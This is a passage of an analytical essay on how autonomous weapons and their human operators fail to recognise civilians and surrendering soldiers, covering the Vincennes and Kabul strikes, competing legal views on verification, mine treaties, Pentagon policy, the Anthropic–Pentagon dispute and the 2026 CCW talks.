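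People may also be deferring to advice in general. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers merely because they were asked twice. It also tested values, so it is weak evidence of whether a cadet would notice a person in a picture.

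None of these experiments tested what happens when a detector misses someone, which is the error that matters most for unrecognised people. An operator can check a machine's identification of someone as an enemy, but a missed person triggers no alert, so the operator has to notice them unprompted. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission and acknowledge that their design couldn't measure it. They also cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators might therefore be least watchful when a detector misses someone after six months of finding everyone.

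### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, as a US diplomat recalls in ADST's oral history *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior military officer.

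The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, with one gun out of action, when the Airbus took off from an airfield that fighter jets also used. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and flew three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, though well within it. A crew member detected a military identification code and reported that the plane was an F-14 fighter, but the airliner was not transmitting that code. His equipment was set to request codes from aircraft near the airfield and did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a reply from another plane.

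One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. In the last 20 to 30 seconds, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but it was above 13,000 feet, higher than his earlier estimate of 11,000.

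The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded accurate data throughout, so the crew had better information than they used. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as capable of identifying types of aircraft, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which would make the case an example of algorithm aversion.

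Crowe argued that the mistakes probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it as a threat. Crowe pointed out that it had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered radio warnings. The same was true of a late airliner whose pilots weren't listening to the right frequency. If Crowe was right, the captain was applying something close to a broad target profile, and a machine with the same criteria would also have fired.

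Crowe cleared the captain of culpable conduct and blamed Iran above all, a judgement that deserves some caution because he was reviewing his own side. American ships in the Gulf did face real danger. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* there with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired at the jet, and American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules that stressed their duty to defend their ships. Crowe also suggested a change much cheaper than a new weapon, which was to make the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

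### Kabul

The Americans who killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched their target for hours, while the captain of the *Vincennes* had only minutes. Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport, and the US military expected another attack. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a team in Qatar wrongly took Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed his car. A drone then fired a missile at him. According to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, the dead included Ahmadi, three of his children and a two-year-old called Hayat.

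Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the second official inquiry. His investigators interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that he blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. People who already think a man is a bomber may assume that the containers he is loading into a car hold explosives.

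Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the inquiry also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, which the strike team didn't notice. Said, quoted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, stressed that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had to decide within hours. His caution is fair, since a faint shape is easier to find once the viewer knows that a child died there. Still, two minutes would have been enough to hold fire if somebody had seen the evidence.

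The Kabul team therefore made two separate mistakes, misjudging who Ahmadi was and overlooking people near him. Software that detected the child might have stopped the missile, but it couldn't have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how visible the child was or whether anyone on the team had doubts about Ahmadi.

### Arkin's case for the machine

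Ronald Arkin argues against relying on soldiers partly because an uncrewed weapon can risk waiting. He also points out that soldiers get angry, frightened and tired, and that some break the law. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

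Stress also distorts what people perceive. Arkin uses the *Vincennes* as an example of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under pressure fit new information to the story they expect. A machine reading the altitude would not have fitted it to an expected story, and could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin adds that a robot deployed alongside soldiers could discourage abuses by recording them.

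Arkin and his colleagues designed software called an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any that break them. In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cemeteries. Arkin doesn't claim that such machines are ready, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet a suitable standard. He thinks they need only outperform people, who are far from perfect, and that a permanent ban would be wrong if they might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

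That is a reasonable standard, but Arkin's best evidence concerns people whom soldiers saw and harmed anyway. Removing anger from a weapon doesn't help it detect a passenger behind steel. The governor could protect the cemetery because somebody had entered its location on a map, but a family in a requisitioned truck would not be on any map. Even if the rules were perfect, the family would still die, because the software would have no data showing they were there.

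A fault in shared software can also cause the same mistake in every weapon that runs it, whereas a frightened soldier makes one mistake at one checkpoint. Arkin's supporters can answer that an engineer can correct every copy at once, while armies have to train each new soldier from the beginning. But engineers can correct a mistake only if somebody discovers it, which is least likely when the victims never appeared in the weapon's data.

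Another reply to Arkin is that an army can use the governor and still keep a human operator. If software is good at spotting unlawful attacks, it can block them after a person has approved them, so an attack goes ahead only if the person approves it and the software doesn't block it. This answers most of Arkin's worries about angry soldiers. It doesn't help where no person can act in time, as in missile defence, which is where his argument is strongest.

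### Lewis's case for a warning

Larry Lewis studied civilian casualties at CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the military. In his reviews of American operations, he found that people often killed civilians after mistaking them for fighters or failing to notice them near a target. Nearly all of these attacks had a human in the loop. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he concluded that the debate focuses too much on the person who makes the final decision to fire. He wanted human control throughout the process, from designing and testing the weapon to gathering intelligence and planning the attack.

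*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which Lewis later wrote with Andrew Ilachinski, proposes using AI to warn operators when somebody walks into the target area, or when the scene no longer matches the picture planners used to estimate civilian deaths. AI could also recognise protected symbols such as a red cross, and detect when a tracking system has switched from the intended car to a similar one.

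The case of the child in Kabul illustrates what the first kind of warning might achieve. Software can keep checking the edge of a picture while the crew concentrates on a suspect, and the warning would have reached people who could still hold fire. This is a better way to use automation to protect unrecognised people than Arkin's, because it adds a check whose errors differ from the crew's.

There are two main objections. Users may turn down or ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms, much as Uber suppressed its car's braking. And if the detector is usually right, users may look less carefully when it raises no alarm. The detector then helps only if it adds more detections than users lose by looking less carefully. Suppose a crew alone notices people at 60 of 100 occupied sites, but at only 40 once it has a detector. If the detector finds people at half of the remaining 60, the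 total rises to 70. If it finds people at only a quarter of them, the total is 55, which is worse than the crew alone. An army could measure this by having crews judge recorded scenes with and without the detector.

Lewis's findings also don't show that people are worse than autonomous weapons. Reviews of known incidents can reveal why civilians died, but they leave out attacks that a person called off and deaths that nobody reported.

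### Approve, supervise or set limits

An army can require a person to approve each strike, let the weapon attack unless a supervisor vetoes it, or set limits before launch on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Each arrangement protects people in a different way.

| Who might go unrecognised | Approval of each strike | Supervision with a veto | Limits set beforehand |
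|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the target | Only with information from beyond the weapon's sensors | Same, with less time to use it | Well, if the weapon may attack only targets that never carry civilians |
| People near the target | Well, if they are visible when the operator looks | Sometimes, including people who arrive late | Well in an empty area, poorly in a town |
| People whose legal status the software cannot judge | Best chance, given time and local knowledge | Seldom enough time | Only by ruling out people as targets and avoiding places where they live |
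| Fighters who have surrendered or are wounded | Until the moment of approval | Until the last chance to abort | Only by ruling out people as targets |

Approval is the best of the three for judging context, but it doesn't account for what changes after the operator approves the attack. If a soldier raises his hands ten seconds later, somebody must still be able to stop the weapon. A veto allows this, but it is a weak safeguard on its own because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is too busy to intervene. With 20 drones and 45 seconds for each review, a supervisor would be looking at something else three-quarters of the time.

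Limits on where and when a weapon may attack are the bluntest method, but they need neither a radio link nor a watchful operator at the moment of attack. Of the three methods, only limits can protect people whom neither the sensor nor the operator could detect, because they keep the weapon away from places where such people are likely to be. Their weakness is that somebody has to predict where people will be. A field that was empty when the commander drew the boundary may have refugees in it by evening, so much of the protection comes from keeping the time limit short.

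Armies can combine the methods. A commander could send a loitering munition to attack artillery in farmland that its residents have left, and limit it to two hours and one attack. An operator would check a second source before approving the target, and could abort until the final seconds. If the link failed before approval, the munition would ditch in an empty field. These limits would prevent some successful attacks, especially against an enemy with good jammers. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot take most of these steps, so the safety of people nearby depends mainly on where the captain has taken the ship, when the crew switches the system on and which aircraft they have set it to ignore.

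## What do law and military policy require when people may be present?

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must obey the same law as a soldier who fires a rifle. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. The United States never joined the protocol, but Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The duty is worded as if somebody knows what the target is, but the user of an autonomous weapon knows only what kind of target it will look for.

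### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC wants the user to make the legal judgement when activating the weapon. In its view, each strike is a separate attack, but all of these attacks begin at activation, because that is the last moment when a person is certain to be involved. The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it occurs, even if circumstances change in ways the user could reasonably foresee.

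Distinction is easiest to judge in advance for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and only while destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave, so a commander who set a weapon to attack such hotels for six hours would need to know who was staying in them throughout that time.

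Proportionality is harder, because the user may not know a particular strike's expected civilian harm or military advantage. Suppose a weapon could attack any of four radar vehicles. Three are in empty fields, but a strike on the fourth would probably kill 12 civilians in a nearby building. The average is three deaths per strike, which a commander might consider acceptable for a radar. On the ICRC's reading, the average is irrelevant, and if 12 deaths would be excessive, the commander has to keep the weapon away from the fourth vehicle or not use the weapon.

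The ICRC is more flexible about military advantage. An army that sends several loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system may judge the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole operation. If the strikes have no common aim, each must be justified by its own advantage.

The duty to take precautions affects the choice of weapon. The law may require an army to use a remotely operated drone instead of an autonomous weapon if the drone is feasible to use and would let somebody warn residents or call off the attack. The ICRC also holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism don't fulfil the duty by themselves. The same presumably applies to a hold-fire rule.

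### Why Sari thinks the duty continues after launch

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Somebody or something must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the facts make the target a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is that target. He calls the last task "individuation".

He argues that the duty applies to a particular person or object. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but knowing this isn't enough to determine whether the shape in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When the user activates the weapon, it has not yet found an object to check, so the user cannot complete the duty then and the weapon has to perform the last task later.

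His simpler example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar signals and attacks when one matches its stored library of hostile radars. Its manufacturer says it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The user has decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the weapon recognises them by the signal that defines them as hostile radars. The signal does not show who, if anyone, is standing beside the radar.

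For a harder case, Sari imagines a version of a real guided bomb, the SPICE-250, with more autonomy. This hypothetical version searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds, and tracks the one it selects until impact. It recognises both kinds of target by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legal category. It does more of the verification than the weapon in the easier case, and more can go wrong.

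Sari thinks the ICRC should drop its claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to machines. He argues that if only people may make these assessments, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because no person can finish verifying a target that the weapon has yet to find. The ICRC doesn't believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. The protocol places the duty on people, but Sari finds nothing in it that limits the tools they may use to carry it out.

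The ICRC could reply that if a user has checked that everything in an area that could trigger a weapon is a lawful target, the user has in effect verified each target in advance. This argument works fairly well for a gun that fires at incoming missiles over an empty sea. But it fails where the weapon might mistake a lorry for a launcher, because the lawfulness of the strike then depends on a match that the weapon has not yet made. The two positions therefore differ least in the settings where armies mostly use these weapons now, and most in towns.

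Neither law nor military policy requires certainty, since the duty is to do what is feasible. Sari finds that armies accept different amounts of doubt. Britain's manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. In the invented road example, only 39% of matches were military vehicles, so a match alone would fail even Norway's test. With the narrower profile, 74% of matches were military vehicles, so a match alone would pass Norway's test but might not meet France's.

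Sari thinks that whether the law requires people to help verify a target depends on what is feasible. If they can verify it with more confidence than the weapon can, he thinks the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. If involving them would take so long that the attack lost almost all its military value, he would let the weapon do all the verification, provided it could resolve enough of the doubt and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

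Sari also argues that nobody can judge proportionality until the weapon has found its target. He describes three ways users could comply. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. Software can make the judgement, though he considers this beyond current AI. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which he thinks would severely limit its usefulness.

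That last option is a hold-fire rule, which cannot protect a family the sensors miss. The ICRC's approach protects that family better because it depends on what the commander knows about the place, not on what the weapon detects. The ICRC's approach and Sari's lead to the same answer in the truck example. The ICRC would object that the commander could foresee civilian trucks, and on Sari's analysis the weapon cannot verify how a particular truck is being used.

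### What states did about mines

States have written rules for weapons that cannot tell who sets them off. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lost control of them, and anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Navies had to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce dangerous areas as soon as military needs allowed. They could not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, but a navy could evade that rule by claiming a second aim.

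These rules limited where a mine could be and how long it stayed dangerous, but did not require it to distinguish a liner from a battleship. The CCW's 1980 mine protocol, tightened in 1996, took the same approach on land. Armies had to fence, mark and watch many anti-personnel minefields. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days.

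Most states decided that this was not enough. In the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 they gave up anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then. But the treaty covers only mines designed for a person to set off. It still permits anti-vehicle mines, which a bus can trigger as easily as an army truck. Civilians in vehicles still depend on the older restrictions for protection from these mines.

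Five countries have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five cited the growing military threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the legality of this is disputed because a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. These governments have a serious argument, since minefields slow an invading army and a ban that binds only the defender may lead to more deaths. But any mines they lay will remain a danger to their own citizens after a war.

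The ICRC thinks bans work best when states agree them before anyone has used the weapon in battle. Its examples are certain exploding bullets, which states renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995. The withdrawals partly support this view, because governments are reluctant to give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps. But they also show that a ban agreed in safer times may not survive a new threat. It is also too late to ban autonomous weapons in general before they are used, because armies have relied on some for decades.

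### What the ICRC would ban and limit

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It says these probably include weapons that incorporate machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation, and some swarms. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting targets, places, duration and numbers of strikes, and requiring human supervision wherever feasible. A weapon that nobody could supervise would have to destroy or disable itself.

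| Proposed rule | Whom it could protect | Who could still go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | People hit because software behaved in ways its user could not foresee | People inside an object that a predictable weapon correctly matches |
| Ban weapons that target people | Civilians mistaken for fighters, and soldiers on foot who are wounded or surrendering | People inside or beside a vehicle |
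| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Families in trucks of a type the enemy also uses | Crews, prisoners and people near a tank |
| Use weapons only where no civilians are present | Civilian passengers and passers-by | Civilians whose presence the user failed to discover, and all soldiers |
| Limit area, duration and number of strikes | People who would have arrived later | People already there but hidden |
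| Require supervision and a way to stop the weapon | People a supervisor notices in time | People neither the sensors nor the supervisor can detect |

The rules work best together. Unlike a better camera, the limit on targets would protect a family in a requisitioned truck even if every sensor missed them, because the weapon could not attack trucks of that kind.

The limit on places is harder to justify in full. Read literally, it would forbid an automatic missile defence over an inhabited city, even though the people below may die if the system waits for human approval. A rule could exempt weapons that attack only incoming missiles and drones, but the user would still have to consider where the debris might land.

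The proposed rules also leave combatants inside a target largely unprotected. The ICRC would ban a weapon that homes in on soldiers but permit one that homes in on a tank, although the makers of both expect them to kill soldiers. The legal reason is that an enemy tank is very likely still to be a lawful target an hour after the weapon is activated, whereas a soldier on foot may have surrendered. The deaths of the tank's crew also don't count in the proportionality test, which covers only harm to civilians.

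A tank's crew may climb out and raise their hands in surrender, or lie wounded inside after an earlier hit. The hull would still match a profile based on shape, so a new strike could kill people who are hors de combat. A troop carrier might also hold captured soldiers from the attacker's own side. A human gunner may also be unable to tell who is inside, but can sometimes notice an open hatch or a crew standing beside the vehicle. Short time limits and supervision reduce this danger. Designers could also require a sign that the vehicle is still fighting, such as movement or a radar signal, though this would spare some crews who are waiting in ambush.

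The law also forbids attackers from conducting a battle on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of weapons that target people could break this rule if it cannot recognise surrender or wounds, because it could repeatedly strike soldiers who are already out of the fight.

The organisation bases many of these proposals on existing law, which requires parties to Additional Protocol I to review new weapons before using them. The organisation wants weapons reviewed again when machine learning changes how they select or attack targets. New rules would still matter because, as Sari's analysis shows, governments disagree about what the existing ones require.

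### What the Pentagon requires

The United States regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which is military policy, not a statute. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and know how to turn it off.

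Designers must also reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". These include using force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and causing unacceptable collateral damage. Hitting the family in the truck would be an unintended engagement if the commander meant to hit soldiers, but hitting the crew of a correctly identified tank would not.

Under the US directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before development and again before deployment. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons that target people nor confines autonomous weapons to places without civilians, so it leaves much more to commanders than the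 ICRC would. But its testing rules are more specific than anything in the law of armed conflict, and a good test could expose a faulty target profile before the weapon killed anyone.

Sari cites the January 2023 version. His references run to 19 August 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had published no replacement by then, though it could have made a later or unpublished change.

### Can an AI company set its own limits?

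In early 2026 Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, tried to impose a stricter rule than the Pentagon's. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contracts to allow any lawful use of AI models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

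The Pentagon replied that the law and elected governments, not a private company, should decide what the armed forces may do. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures while other proceedings continued.

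OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the same dispute. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot, the clause seems to add little to existing policy. OpenAI has said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later rule changes would at least not loosen the restriction.

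Both sides in the Anthropic dispute had a point. Engineers may know best when a model is unreliable, but a country cannot easily plan its defence around conditions that each supplier sets. Whichever side prevails, a company's limits apply only to its own models, so they would not affect a mine, a Harpy, or a weapon whose makers trained their own software.

### What governments and campaigners want

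Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that they have big advantages, which could reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. It also wants the CCW to remain the only forum for the talks.

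The United States has likewise argued that autonomy can protect civilians. Its 2018 paper for the CCW talks gave examples such as munitions that disable themselves, better information about where civilians are, and robots that spare soldiers from having to shoot in self-defence. At the 2021 review conference, it proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the idea received little support, and criticises voluntary measures for enabling widespread use of autonomous weapons. The group held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations that year. At earlier CCW meetings, Israel said that existing law is adequate and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it.

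Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to human judgment in the experts' text set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. China takes a middle position. It told the September meeting that it supports further development of rules and a next step that everyone can accept.

Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves countries too much room to interpret it on their own. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches" and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. It proposed negotiating a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined the proposal, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relays Reuters' reporting.

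In its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that armies are already testing and deploying these weapons and that rules must be in place before the weapons become entrenched.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things.

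| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40 | New law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons, as counted by Human Rights Watch |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft, in a joint statement reported by Reaching Critical Will |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Negotiations based on the same draft, as counted by Stop Killer Robots (2026) |
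| October 2026 | 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC |
| November 2026 | More than 95 | A treaty, as counted by Stop Killer Robots at the review conference |

The figure of 163 is the number of states that voted in favour in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It does not include states that voted against or abstained. It exceeds the CCW's whole membership of 128 because every UN member can vote in the committee. A year earlier, a General Assembly resolution had asked CCW members to complete their experts' text "with a view to future negotiation". Such resolutions show wide political support but cannot oblige the CCW to start negotiating.

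### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW's expert group agreed its text after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. States had not yet made the text public when AFP reported the agreement in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at the September meeting recorded by the United Nations. He said it defines the weapons, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance. He said it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, and includes measures on risk reduction and accountability.

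The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, would require states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law. It uses "must only" where an earlier draft used "may only". Human control would not have to be constant or direct, and responsibility could not pass to a machine. Important functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

That draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which leaves the dispute between Sari and the ICRC unsettled. Sari points out that the phrase could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for the assessments. A weapon could finish verifying its own target only under the second reading.

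The final wording may differ from the June draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In August the ICRC (2026) had asked states to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither appears in the chair's summary, so the final text may lack the two rules that would do most to protect people a weapon's sensors cannot classify.

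### What the November conference decided

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and extended the expert group's work through 2027 and 2028. According to A News, the group will develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

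The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so members agreed on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia did not. Khaama Press puts the number of supporters at around 100 and lists Israel among the opponents.

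A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and complained that delegates had excluded outside organisations from many discussions.

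The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a protocol in 2028, even if the other 127 want it. The rule has a purpose, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without the countries that build most of them, but it also lets those countries veto restrictions on themselves.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly, and Human Rights Watch pointed in 2021 to the independent talks that produced the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia calls other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty could contain stricter rules, such as a ban on weapons that target people, and might discourage even countries that refused to sign from using the weapons it prohibits. It would legally bind only the states that joined, and some of them might later leave, as some have left the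 Mine Ban Treaty.
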